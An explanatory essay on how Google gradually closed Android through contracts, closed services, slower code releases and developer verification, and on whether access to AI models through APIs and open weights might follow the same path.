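# Android's Path from Open to Closed, and Whether Access to AI Models Will Follow It

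## What "open" means for a phone operating system and for an AI model

Android is the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Google leads its development, and since 21 October 2008 anyone has been able to download its source code, change it and put it on a phone without paying. The Open Handset Alliance (2008), a Google-led group of companies, announced that people could now create a mobile device "without restrictions". The first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1, went on sale a day later, according to the Android Developers Blog's *Android is now Open Source* (2008).

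Google had no phone business to protect at that point. *Google and Android Open Source*, a set of university course notes, treats the giveaway as a new entrant's pricing decision. It quotes Tim Bray, a former Google employee, who recalled years later that a Google vice-president had explained the project to him by saying that Apple was on course to control the mobile internet and its advertising, and that Android needed only enough of the market to stop that.

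Google still publishes Android's code. But a phone maker that wants Google's app store must now pass Google's tests and sign its contracts, most apps rely on Google software that outsiders cannot copy, and Google has moved to verify app developers' identities. Many software companies now build products on AI models that belong to someone else, which puts them in a position like that of early Android developers. Whether they should expect the same tightening depends partly on how well the two cases match, and "open" covers several different arrangements in each.

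### The layers of an Android phone

A platform is a product on which other firms build their own products. *Managing Platform Ecosystems* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) defines it more narrowly, as the components that a family of products shares, which applications can extend and which benefit from network effects. Network effects mean that each new user or application makes the platform more valuable to the others. The applications are complements, which are products that make another product more valuable. The paper calls a platform open to the extent that it places no restrictions on who may take part, develop for it or use it.

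The bottom layer of an Android phone's software is the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), published code that is enough to run a phone. Most of it carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company sell a changed version without publishing its changes. Google chose that licence to encourage wide adoption, according to the project's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)*. A fork is a separate version that someone else builds from published code and runs. Amazon's Kindle Fire tablets run a fork of Android.

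The next layer, Google Play Services, is Google's own closed software and supplies functions that many apps need. According to Google's developer documentation, a developer puts a small "client library" into the app, and the library passes each request to the main Play Services application on the phone, which carries it out. Google updates that application directly, without waiting for the phone maker or the mobile carrier, so users get fixes sooner. This arrangement also keeps that application under Google's control. The Android Open Source Project's documentation notes that AOSP alone cannot support apps that need backend services such as cloud messaging or advanced location. *Google and Android Open Source* reports that most apps use at least one closed Google interface and will not run on plain AOSP.

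The next layer is the Play store, where most users find their apps. A phone maker may ship it only on a certified device. To be certified, a device must meet a published list of hardware and software requirements and pass Google's automated tests, according to the Android Open Source Project. Its maker is then eligible to license the store, Google's apps and the Android trademark, but is not guaranteed a licence. Google's contracts with phone makers set the remaining terms. Apps form the top layer. Users can also install them from outside the official store, which is known as sideloading.

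Android can be open or closed to three groups: phone makers, app developers and users. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) argue in *Opening Platforms* that an owner can open or close each of these roles separately, and they add a fourth, the sponsor who develops the technology. Android's roles are open to different degrees. Any phone maker may use the code. App developers get a public set of programming interfaces, but other interfaces are only for phone makers and Google's partners, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Architecture overview*. The sponsor's role is the least open. Google reviews every change that outsiders propose, builds parts of each new version in private and publishes the source when it considers the version ready. Since 27 March 2025, outsiders have had to propose changes against the latest release because Google made the aosp-main branch read-only.

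### The ladder of access to an AI model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can run the model without them, so access depends largely on who holds the weights and what everyone else may do with the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted access into six levels, which still fit current models.

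At the closed end, only the developer uses the model. Most models spend some time at this stage. Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Fable 5.2 for large software migrations before its release on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Some models never leave this stage, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's Flamingo as an example.

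At the next level up, the developer gives access to selected partners. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that apply and that work on, for instance, cyber defence or biomedical research. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to all users as Fable, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so one set of weights can be available at two levels of access at once. Giving a new model to selected users first and to everyone only later, if at all, is called staged release.

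A company can also offer the model only inside a finished product. Bengio and colleagues cite the image generator Midjourney v7, which people can use only through Midjourney's own interface.

API access goes further because it lets other firms build products that use the model. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that lets one program use another. The customer's software sends requests to the model on the owner's computers and receives answers, and the customer pays by volume. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 12 cents, and a million such requests cost $120,000. The supplier may also compete with its customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*,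 point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to application developers and then build, buy or invest in applications of their own.

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. In October 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But to use a model, a person also needs hardware that can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes this distinction between available and accessible models, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts a user as having effective access to a large model such as Kimi K3 only once they also have whatever is needed to run it.

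The most open developers also release the training code and data. A public consortium in Switzerland did this with a national model trained on public supercomputers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but such releases are rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source. Its definition for AI, quoted in Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and adjust it, but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Foster reports that critics call it "open washing" when companies claim the credit of openness while meeting only part of the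 definition.

Outsiders can also obtain a model's abilities without its owner's consent through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. API access can be enough. Commey lists distillation, theft and the release of a comparable model abroad among the ways a well-resourced group could obtain a substitute for a restricted model. Owners try to block distillation. Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for prompts it identified as attempts to extract the model's abilities for rival systems, and had an older, weaker model answer them.

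### How far the two match

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared levels of access to AI models with ordinary software, matching hosted models to consumer cloud services and fully open models to open-source programs. Android combines both kinds of software in one product, so it can be compared with AI models in a similar way.

| What outsiders get | On Android | With an AI model | Can the owner withdraw it? |
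|---|---|---|---|
| A copy to keep and change | AOSP code | Open weights (Mistral Large 4) | No, though later versions may stay private |
| A service on the owner's terms | Play store, Google Play Services | API access (Claude Fable 5.2) | Yes |
| Early or fuller access for chosen partners | Android code before its public release | Staged release (Claude Mythos 5.2) | Yes |
| A finished product only | Google Maps, YouTube | Midjourney v7 | Yes |

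Open weights resemble AOSP because nobody can recall a copy. Hosting sites can delete a model's files, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual users, but copies on other people's machines survive. The original developer also cannot make sure that a correction reaches every copy, just as the maker of an Android fork has to bring in Google's later changes itself. But AOSP is source code that a company can read and rebuild, while weights without data and training code are closer to a finished program that can be adjusted.

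API access resembles the Play store because the owner sets the terms and can end access. Commey notes that a provider that hosts its model can monitor use, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Governments can also force a withdrawal. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that earlier Fable and Mythos models went off the market after government directives. In one respect, developers who rely on an API are more exposed than those who rely on the Play store. An app removed from the store usually keeps working on phones that already have it, and new users may be able to sideload it. A product that relies on a hosted model stops working when access ends, unless its developer has another model ready.

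The match fails on cost. One more copy of AOSP costs Google practically nothing, whereas a model served over an API uses its owner's computing power every time. Parker and Van Alstyne's model of platform openness helps to show why this matters. A sponsor owns a platform worth V and gives away a share σ of it, losing σV in sales. Developers use what they receive to produce applications, in quantity y₁ in a first period and y₂ in a second, and the sponsor gets half of the revenue. Its profit is

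π = V(1 − σ) + ½py₁ + ½δpy₂

where p is the price of a unit of application and δ discounts the later period. Giving more away sacrifices direct sales and raises y₁ and y₂. The formula has no term for the cost of serving developers, because Parker and Van Alstyne assume that extra copies are free to produce, which is reasonable for phone software. If each unit of application instead used up computing power worth s, the sponsor would earn ½p − s on it, and free access could pay only where half the price exceeded s.

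An AI company that offered its model free over an API, as Google gave away Android, would therefore face costs that rose with use. Those costs give it a reason to charge for use and limit it even if it isn't trying to shut out rivals, so a usage cap is weak evidence that a provider is following Google's path. With open weights, whoever runs the model bears the cost. Ben Evans (2026) wrote of Google's plan to run AI models on Android phones that a company has no marginal cost if its users supply the computing power. However, the vast majority of Android phones in use were not powerful enough.

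### Four things an owner can close

Closure is any step by which an owner narrows who may use, change or build on a platform, or on what terms. It can affect the code, the terms, the distribution or the best version. Google closes code when it builds a function into Play Services and leaves it out of AOSP. An AI company that has published weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, can do something similar by withholding the weights of its next model.

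A company can change what people may do with a product by changing its terms, without changing the product itself. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from mid-2026, accepts Claude Fable 5's limits on hacking and bioweapons but objects to Anthropic's restrictions on developers using the model to build competing language models.

Whoever controls distribution decides who can reach customers. A fork of Android may be legal and complete and still have no access to the Play Store. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is deciding who may have an account or who passes a verification programme.

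An owner can also publish a useful version and reserve the best one for partners. According to Esper, which sells software for managing Android devices, phone makers generally get Android code before its public release only if they agree to put Google's services on their devices. Anthropic separates Fable and Mythos in the same way, although it cites the risk of misuse as its reason.

Arguments about Android often go wrong by treating these meanings of "open" as one. Its code still carries a permissive licence, but Android has closed in ways the licence doesn't show. For example, a phone maker would struggle to sell a fork without Google's store.

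People draw different conclusions about AI from this history. Some think companies open a platform to win a market and close it once they have won, so developers who build on AI models should expect what happened on Android. Others think access to models is tightening, but because of misuse, copying by rivals and a shortage of computing power. A third group thinks AI providers compete hard for customers, who can switch or use several models at once, so a provider that closed its platform would mostly lose business.

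## How Google kept control of the companies that make Android phones

Google earned its money from search advertising, and in the mid-2000s people were about to do much of their searching on phones, where other companies chose the software. In 2005 Google bought the firm that had started Android, and in 2007 it announced that it would give the software away.

Many of Google's internal papers from those years are public because Oracle, which had bought Java's owner, Sun Microsystems, sued Google over Java code in Android. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume 2* reprints some of them. These suggest that the fear of Apple that Tim Bray recalled came later. A July 2005 presentation shows that the Android team wanted to break the hold of Microsoft and Symbian, then the dominant suppliers of phone software. A December 2008 introduction to Android describes service providers, of which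 Google was one, as at the mercy of whoever controlled access to users.

The 2005 presentation also describes how each party would benefit. Phone makers would save money on every handset because the operating system was free. Mobile carriers could add features quickly. Google would have "more control of the user experience" and have its own apps built into the phones. The team wanted makers and carriers to see Android as a "non-threatening" way to make phones from different companies compatible.

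In February 2006, the Android team told Google's executives that it was forming an alliance to make Android the standard for modern handsets and to block Microsoft. Google and more than thirty other companies announced the Open Handset Alliance in November 2007. Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, later recalled in *I think I’m having a Gene Amdahl moment* (2011) that all the founding members had agreed not to fragment Android, meaning not to split it into incompatible versions.

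Google recovered the cost of the free software through advertising. A Google executive told shareholders in 2010 that people with Android phones searched twice as much as others, and called Android "hugely profitable". An economist testifying for Oracle in 2016 put Android's revenue at a little over $18 billion in 2015 and more than $42 billion since 2008, most of it from advertising and apps.

### Control was part of the plan

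Early papers suggest that Google was already considering limits on Android's openness in July 2005, rather than changing its mind after an open start. The team was deciding whether to develop Android in public with outside programmers or to build each version internally and release the code once it was stable. A footnote proposed adding a condition to the open-source licence that would require anyone using the code to stay compatible with Google's programming interfaces. The licence eventually used for the Android Open Source Project (AOSP) has no such condition, and Google put the requirement into contracts instead.

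By September 2006, the Android team had decided to publish the whole system only after the first devices reached the market, according to its slides for China Mobile. But it released the code a day before the first phone.

A slide from another internal presentation became the best-known evidence of this thinking after the judge in Oracle's case made it public. The slide included the question "If we gave it away, how can we ensure we get to benefit from ..." AppleInsider's *Google plotted to give Motorola early advantage over other Android licensees* reports two policies from the slide. The first was to develop Android in private and release the source code once the work was complete. The second was to give early access to partners who built devices to Google's specification, such as Motorola and the carrier Verizon. Those partners would get a "non-contractual time to market advantage" and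 would follow Google's standard in return.

AppleInsider gives no date for the slide, so the slide alone cannot show what Google intended before launch. The papers from 2005 and 2006 show that Google meant to control the timing of releases and the compatibility of devices from the start, but they give no sign that Google expected so much of Android to move into closed software later.

Google showed its control over timing in 2011 with Android 3.0, or Honeycomb, a version for tablets. Motorola sold the first Honeycomb tablet, through Verizon, while Google held back the source code. Rubin responded to critics in a blog post that April, saying that the Android team was still bringing Honeycomb's features to phones and that Google would publish the code when that work was finished. Rubin called the delay temporary and denied any change in strategy. The 2006 slides suggest that denial was accurate.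 Google released Honeycomb's code in November 2011, as part of the history of Android 4.0.

The research firm VisionMobile tried to measure this kind of control in the same year. Its Open Governance Index scored eight open-source projects on matters such as who could see the code early, influence its development and make their own versions. Android scored lowest, at 23%, and Eclipse, a set of programming tools, scored highest, at 84%. Android could come last despite its very permissive licence because the index measured how companies ran their projects.

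### Three contracts

AOSP's licence left phone makers free, so Google bound them with contracts covering things that AOSP did not include: the Play Store, Google's apps and a share of advertising revenue. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives a detailed public account of these contracts in *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), on Google's appeal against a European fine. Cheng (2016) described the same system from inside Google in *ACHP offsite agenda*, an email with slides for staff.

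A phone maker first had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising that every device it sold with Android or a fork of it, even one without Google apps, would meet Google's published requirements and pass Google's tests. By 2016, Google was calling this promise the Android Compatibility Commitment. According to Cheng's slides, Google granted exceptions case by case.

The maker could then sign a distribution agreement, which gave it the Play Store and Google's other apps for free. In return, it had to install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser on each device that carried the store. It also had to put the Play Store and a search box on the main home screen. In the slides, Cheng stresses that makers were still free to decide device by device whether to use Google's apps, and to install competing apps beside them.

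Revenue-share agreements removed much of that freedom. Google paid part of its advertising revenue to makers and carriers that kept competing search services off their phones. Until March 2014, some of these agreements applied to a whole range of devices, so a company that put a rival search app on one model risked losing the payments for the entire range. Google gradually replaced them with agreements for single devices. Between 2011 and 2016, the two kinds together covered more than half of the phones and tablets with Google's apps sold in the European Economic Area.

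| Contract | What the maker received | What it promised | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-fragmentation agreement | The right to sign a distribution agreement | To sell only versions of Android that met Google's requirements | Every Android device it sold |
| Distribution agreement | Play Store, Google's apps and closed interfaces | To install Search and Chrome and give Google's apps prominent places | Devices with Google's apps |
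| Revenue-share agreement | Part of Google's advertising revenue | To install no competing search service | An agreed range, later single devices |

Each contract looks less restrictive alone than in combination with the others. The distribution agreement allowed a second search app, but a maker that installed one could lose its revenue share. The EU's General Court, which heard the case before it reached the Court of Justice, found that the European Commission had not properly proved that the range-wide payments were abusive in themselves, but it still took their effect into account when it assessed the other contracts.

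### What one forked phone would have cost

Suppose a phone maker sells twenty Android models, all with Google's apps, and each model sells to a million people a year. The maker wants to sell one model with a fork of Android instead, perhaps because another company offers to pay for a place on the home screen. The figures are invented, but the terms come from the actual contracts.

Suppose a phone maker sells twenty Android models, a million phones of each per year, and switches one model to a fork of Android. The maker expects to lose the Play Store on that model. But selling the forked phone also breaches its anti-fragmentation agreement with Google, and without that agreement it has no right to the distribution agreement that provides the Play Store for the other nineteen models. If the maker earns $10 on each phone and half its customers would refuse an Android phone without the Play Store,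 it stands to lose $95 million a year on those nineteen models. The forked model would have to earn $95 more per phone than the version it replaced to make up for that. The maker would also lose its share of Google's search revenue.

The compatibility rule meant that the maker had to risk nearly its whole Android business on its first attempt at a fork. If the rule had covered only devices with Google's apps, the maker would have risked no more than the $10 million that the one model earned. It could have tried a fork on a small scale and expanded if customers liked it.

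The contracts still allowed a maker to sell a phone without Google's apps, as long as the software met Google's requirements. The Commission concluded that such compatible forks of Android posed no credible competitive threat to Google, so this option did little to help a company that wanted to build a rival platform.

In September 2012, Acer was about to launch a phone in Shanghai with Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, but called off the event. Alibaba said that Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer on Android. Google replied that Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android and that Acer, as a member of the Open Handset Alliance, had promised not to sell such versions. Alibaba denied that Aliyun was a version of Android. Rubin answered that it contained Android's runtime, the part that runs apps, and that companies wanting the benefits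 of Android's ecosystem should choose to be compatible.

Acer had many other Android phones to protect, so Google did not have to win that argument in court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, six of the biggest phone makers similarly refused to build devices for Amazon's fork, telling Amazon they were worried about clearly breaching their agreements with Google.

Carriers and retailers could not sign the compatibility commitment, so Google's staff had to persuade them. In the 2016 emails, one manager wanted colleagues to teach carriers and retailers not to stock uncertified devices. Cheng described the approach to partners as offering a carrot and, if that failed, being "willing to use a stick".

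### From open apps to closed ones

Google also moved functions out of AOSP into its own software, which changed what companies could get without signing a contract. Ron Amadeo documented this in a 2013 article for the technology site Ars Technica, and OSnews summarised the article.

The keyboard and calendar were among the apps that Google moved. AOSP included an open keyboard, but in June 2013 Google put its own closed version, Google Keyboard, on the Play Store. According to Amadeo, Google stopped working on the open version of an app whenever it launched a closed one. The old keyboard's code remained available, but a company running a fork now had to develop it alone, while its competitors got Google's improvements for free.

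OSnews argued that most of Google's apps were replaceable, and pointed to CyanogenMod, a volunteer-built fork whose developers had made their own camera app. It considered Google Play Services a much bigger problem because other companies' apps depend on it. A competent company can write its own keyboard or calendar for a fork, but it can't rewrite thousands of apps that call Google's software for maps, sign-in or messages.

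Google's staff measured that dependence. According to one of the slides that Cheng circulated in 2016, 826 of the 1,000 most popular Android apps, including Facebook and WhatsApp, used at least one Play Services interface. Another slide puts the share at 86%. These figures overstate how many apps would fail without Play Services, since an app may use an interface only for advertising or usage statistics. According to Google's slides, an app can also run without Play Services if someone replaces the missing functions. But replacing them costs money, and a developer has little reason to pay for it until a fork has many users.

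Phone makers that needed the interfaces also had to sign Google's contracts. Play Services worked only with the Play Store, which a maker could get only by signing both the distribution and the anti-fragmentation agreements. Even a maker that only wanted popular apps to show a map correctly therefore had to promise not to sell phones running forks of Android.

The General Court found that this pull grew stronger over time. Google did not dispute that the technical gap between its closed interfaces and AOSP widened throughout 2011 to 2018. Rival search companies found it somewhat easier to compete after Google ended the range-wide search payments in 2014, but the anti-fragmentation agreements became more damaging to forks as the closed interfaces grew.

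Google argued in its defence that makers would have avoided incompatible forks even without the anti-fragmentation agreements, because they wanted Google's interfaces, which it said it was entitled to reserve for compatible devices. The General Court accepted that Amazon's fork may also have failed for other reasons, but held that the agreements had in any case cut it off from makers that might have sold it. The separate effect of the agreements remains uncertain, because nobody can observe what makers would have done without them. If Google was right, its closed software could have kept makers from using incompatible forks almost by itself.

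### The argument from fragmentation

Google's public reason for these rules was that incompatible versions of Android break apps. A developer relies on Android's interfaces working the same way on every phone. If phone makers change those interfaces freely, the developer has to test and fix the app for each version, or stop supporting some versions. Rubin wrote in 2011 that nobody could realistically expect apps to run flawlessly across incompatible devices. Makers could still customise Android's appearance and features, and Rubin pointed to hundreds of different types of device as proof that they did.

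Google's concern about fragmentation was probably sincere, since Google raised it long before Android was dominant. The 2006 slides for China Mobile describe fragmentation as a threat to the value of Linux, the open-source system Android is built on. In October 2005, while negotiating with Sun over Java, Rubin proposed that Google's version pass Sun's compatibility tests before release to avoid fragmentation.

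Rubin also knew that a company could use compatibility tests as a means of control. In March 2006, a colleague mentioned plans for an independent open-source version of Java for phones. Rubin wished its developers luck and warned that Sun decided who could license Sun's compatibility tests. Google later kept a similar power to decide who could license the Play Store.

The European case depended on which devices Google's compatibility rule could cover. The Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on devices with its own apps, where a broken app would hurt Google's reputation, but objected to the same requirement for devices without them. The General Court held that Google's need to keep its own ecosystem compatible did not justify the wider requirement, because an incompatible phone outside that ecosystem does not affect the phones inside it.

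Google argued that bad forks would damage its reputation. The court replied that forbidding the forks' makers to use the names Google and Android would restrict competition less, and that Google had not shown why this would fail. Google also objected to other companies profiting from its technology, but it had chosen to publish the code. The court did not decide how much harm fragmentation would have done. It relied partly on internal documents, from which it concluded that Google had knowingly used the agreements to limit forks' access to the market.

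Google's closed software also weakens the compatibility argument for the contracts. Apps malfunctioned on forks partly because the forks lacked Google's interfaces, and Google decided who could have those. Google had therefore caused some of the incompatibility that the contracts were meant to prevent when it moved functions out of AOSP. Compatibility is a good reason to test phones that carry the Play Store, but a poor reason to stop their makers from also selling forks.

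### Later and less convenient access to the code

Since 2025, Google has changed how and when outsiders receive Android's code. Until then, it still developed some components in public, including the Bluetooth software and the tools for building Android. In March 2025, it moved all of this work into its internal branch, a private copy of the code, as Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025) reported.

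Google made the change because its engineers kept a public and a private copy of Android that had drifted apart, so an edit to one often did not fit the other. Android Authority gives the example of a new accessibility setting at the end of a list, which an engineer had to reconcile by hand because the lists in the two copies had different lengths. Most forks start from finished releases, so they lost little at first. Outside contributors lost the most because they could no longer follow the work as it happened. OSnews accepted that Android was still technically open source but argued that the change made it more closed in practice.

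The change also made a Google licence more useful. Android Authority reports that companies with a licence for Google's apps can see the internal branch, but the Android Open Source Project's *Release lifecycle* describes the branch as open only to Google. Both may be partly right if licensed phone makers receive early releases but can't see the branch where daily work takes place.

Google then made things harder for forks that run on its own Pixel phones. It had long published the Pixel's device trees, files that describe a phone's hardware to the operating system, though no licence required it to. When it released Android 16's code in June 2025, it left them out. Some developers thought this meant Google was ending AOSP. Android Authority reported that Seang Chau, the Google vice-president in charge of Android's platform, denied this but told them the omission was deliberate. Chau wanted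 AOSP to have a test device that did not depend on particular hardware, and Google now supports a virtual phone called Cuttlefish for this purpose.

Google also began taking longer to publish the source code for its updates. It had usually published code within days of updating its Pixels, but it took two months for the Android 16 update of September 2025, according to heise online's *Android* (2026). In January 2026, Google announced that it would publish full source code twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, instead of four times. It said this would simplify development and give outside developers more stable code, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). Google still publishes security patches every month.

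In August 2026, GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused fork that runs on Pixels, complained that Google had made it harder to get the source code for the kernel, the layer that connects a phone's hardware and software. The kernel's licence, unlike that of most of Android, obliges Google to share this code. Google used to post it where anyone could download it immediately. GrapheneOS said developers now had to fill in a form and wait weeks for a link, and that the code arrived without the history of changes that helps them trace faults. Keverenge (2026) asked Google for an explanation but had not received one when *Google is making it harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones* was published. The complaint comes from an interested party and concerns Pixels only.

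In September, GrapheneOS (2026) made the broader complaint that Google had published no source code for the first quarterly update to Android 17, which gave app developers new interfaces. It said this had not happened since Honeycomb, and that only Google's own phones had the new interfaces for the time being. If that is accurate, the delay affected licensed phone makers as well as forks, and gave Google's phones an advantage over its partners' phones.

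The missing code appeared in early December 2026 with the next quarterly update. *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026) describes it as the first full release since June. GrapheneOS had already adapted its system to the new version, but it had to reverse engineer some changes to the Pixel's drivers. GrapheneOS is also preparing phones with Motorola, which will publish the code for its own hardware, so those phones won't depend on Google's form. The next full Android source code release is due in the second quarter of 2027.

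## How Google tightened the rules for app developers and users

Google's contracts bound phone makers, but app developers faced few rules unless they wanted to be in the Play store. Anyone could write an Android app, package it as a single file (an APK) and put it on a website or email it to a friend. Other people could install it without Google approving the app or knowing who wrote it. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, says this freedom has always been Android's selling point and that iPhone users don't really get it.

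### Warnings, scans and device checks

Early versions of Android had one setting that allowed apps from "unknown sources". Since Android 8, released in 2017, users have had to give this permission separately to each app that installs others, such as a browser or an independent store. *Android Developer Verification Discourse*, by agnostic-apollo, who works on the Android command-line app Termux, explains how this puts independent stores at a disadvantage. The Play store comes with a stronger permission that lets it install apps in the background, while a browser or an independent store normally has to ask the user to confirm each new app. Since Android 15, users also can't grant the weaker permission during a phone call, which makes it harder for a scammer to talk them through an installation.

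Google also scans apps for malware with Play Protect, which is on by default on certified devices. SC Media noted in 2025 that Play Protect may scan sideloaded apps too, but that the developers of those apps did not have to identify themselves. Developers on the Play store have had to identify themselves since 2023.

Google lets apps check whether the phone they are running on is certified and unmodified. It first offered this check through SafetyNet, which it later replaced with Play Integrity. An app requests the check through Google's software, Google returns a signed verdict, and the app's developer decides what to do. A bank might refuse to run its app on a modified phone because malware with deep access to the system could steal a customer's login.

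The standard check depends on Google's certification, so a fork such as GrapheneOS fails it however secure it is. Users can still install the fork, but a banking app's developer may block them from using the app, based on a judgement that only Google can issue.

### Registering a developer and an app

In August 2025, Google announced that it would also check who had written an app. Frey (2025) wrote in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that these devices would accept only apps registered by verified developers. Google would confirm the developer's identity without reviewing the app's content, which Frey compared to an airport checking travelers' IDs separately from screening their bags.

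To open a full distribution account, an individual developer must submit a government photo ID and proof of address, and confirm an email address and phone number, according to Google's *Register for full distribution*. An organisation also needs a verified website, official documents and a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain. The account costs $25.

The developer then registers each app. Every Android app has a package name, such as com.example.timetable, and a digital signature that its developer makes with a private key. The developer gives Google the package name and a fingerprint of the certificate that matches the key. According to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, if the app already exists, the developer must also add a short code from Google to a copy of the app, sign that copy and upload it. This proves that the developer has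 the private key without sharing it.

A Google service on the phone, Android Developer Verifier, checks that the app belongs to a verified developer, according to Google's *Learn about Android developer verification*. Someone who hides malware in a copy of a bank's app can't sign it with the bank's key, so the copy won't match the bank's registration. Google can apply the rule to phones running versions as old as Android 7 because it delivers the updates through Google Play Services, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*.

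Developers who don't want a full account have two other options.

| Route | What Google asks for | Fee | Reach | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | Photo ID and proof of address | $25 | Unlimited | Install as before |
| Limited account | Legal name and address, without ID | None | 50 devices | Accept an invitation |
| No registration | Nothing | None | Unlimited, outside stores that require verification | Complete the "advanced flow" or use ADB |

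Google's rule exempts apps installed from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developers' tool. It also exempts apps that an organisation distributes through its own store to phones it manages.

The limited account is for students and hobbyists. It launched in August 2026 with a cap of 20 devices. Google has since raised the cap to 50, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, though some of Google's pages still list 20. Each recipient has to authorise their device through a link or QR code. According to Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices*, the account requires a Google payments profile containing the developer's legal name and address, so it isn't anonymous.

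### How the plan changed after protests

Under the original plan, the rule would have covered any app installed on a certified device, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extending to other countries from 2027. Google had already promised an account for hobbyists, but users could have installed unregistered apps only through ADB.

In November 2025, after complaints from developers and experienced users, Google promised an "advanced flow", a procedure for allowing unregistered apps on a phone. The announcement was "good news" to agnostic-apollo, a critic who had accepted that malware was a serious problem and objected mainly to the lack of such an option. Google explained the procedure in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Google tries to calm backlash over Android developer verification* described this as an attempt to show that Android could stay open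 while Google tightened its controls.

Google then made the first phase much narrower, announcing in June 2026 that it would begin with apps installed from seven stores: its own and those of Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi (Google, 2026).

Reports still disagree about the scope because some of Google's pages describe the older plan. *Understanding Android developer verification* applies the September deadline to "any app installed" in the four countries. But in an FAQ entry dated 15 July 2026, Google states that the rule does not yet apply to apps from other stores or to apps that users sideload. On 29 September, the day before enforcement began, Google added a clarification to *Android developer verification* (2026) that the first phase covered participating stores. Someone in Brazil who downloads an unregistered app from a website can therefore still install it as before.

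The first phase changed little for most developers on the Play store, because they had already verified their identities and Google registered 99% of their apps automatically. But the remaining apps faced removal from the Play store worldwide unless their developers registered them by 30 September, according to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026).

Google set out the next stage in November 2026 in *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027*. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven distributors, and Google will extend it to every source of apps "over several months" (quoted in Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

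### One hobbyist's app

Suppose a hobbyist in Brazil writes a bus timetable app and posts it on a website without registering it. A friend downloads it at six on a Saturday evening.

Under the old rules, Android warns the friend that the browser wants to install an unknown app. The friend opens the settings, gives the browser permission, returns to the file and taps "Install". Play Protect may scan the app. If it finds nothing wrong, the friend can look up buses a minute or two later.

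Once the new rule covers direct downloads, the verifier will find no registration for the app. The friend will first have to turn on developer mode by tapping the phone's build number seven times. In the developer settings, the friend must then allow apps from unverified developers, enter a PIN and confirm that nobody is pressuring them. After that, the friend must restart the phone and wait 24 hours.

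On Sunday evening, the friend goes back to the settings, proves their identity again with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The phone still warns that the developer is unverified, but the friend can tap "Install Anyway". The wait happens once per phone rather than once per app. If the friend chose seven days, though, they can't install a new version of the timetable a month later until they allow unregistered apps again.

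The friend could avoid the wait by installing the app from a computer with ADB. The hobbyist could also open a limited account and invite the friend, which would work well for a family but not for 200 passengers. To reach that many, the hobbyist would have to register fully or ask every passenger to complete the advanced flow. Registering takes one person about ten minutes, costs $25 and requires an ID. Many developers will probably register rather than lose users, even though Google doesn't force them to.

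### Google's figures on malware and scams

In August 2025, Frey reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on the Play store. By March 2026, Google's figure was over 90 times for "sideloaded sources". Google didn't explain in its posts whether it was counting apps, installations or infected phones, and the increase may reflect a change in what it counted. It also gave no rate for either source. A ratio of 90 would mean that about one sideloaded installation in 1,100 was malicious if the Play rate were one in 100,000, or one in 11,000 if the Play rate were one in a million.

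The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of identity checks. Google verifies developers on the Play store, but it also reviews and scans their apps and removes bad ones. Any of these measures could account for much of the gap.

Google's *Android developer verification balancing openness and choice with safety* also cites a 2025 report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, in which 57% of surveyed adults had experienced a scam in the past year and consumers worldwide had lost $442 billion. Those figures cover all scams, including ones that developer verification would not prevent because they involve no malicious app, such as when a victim transfers money to a fake landlord.

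The most relevant evidence on whether verifying developers helps comes from the Play store, where Google has done it since 2023. Raz Lev, speaking for Google in a video quoted by agnostic-apollo, reported a "double digit reduction in bad actor activity" but did not remember the numbers. That could mean 10% or 90%, so his statement supports the claim that verification helps but doesn't show how much.

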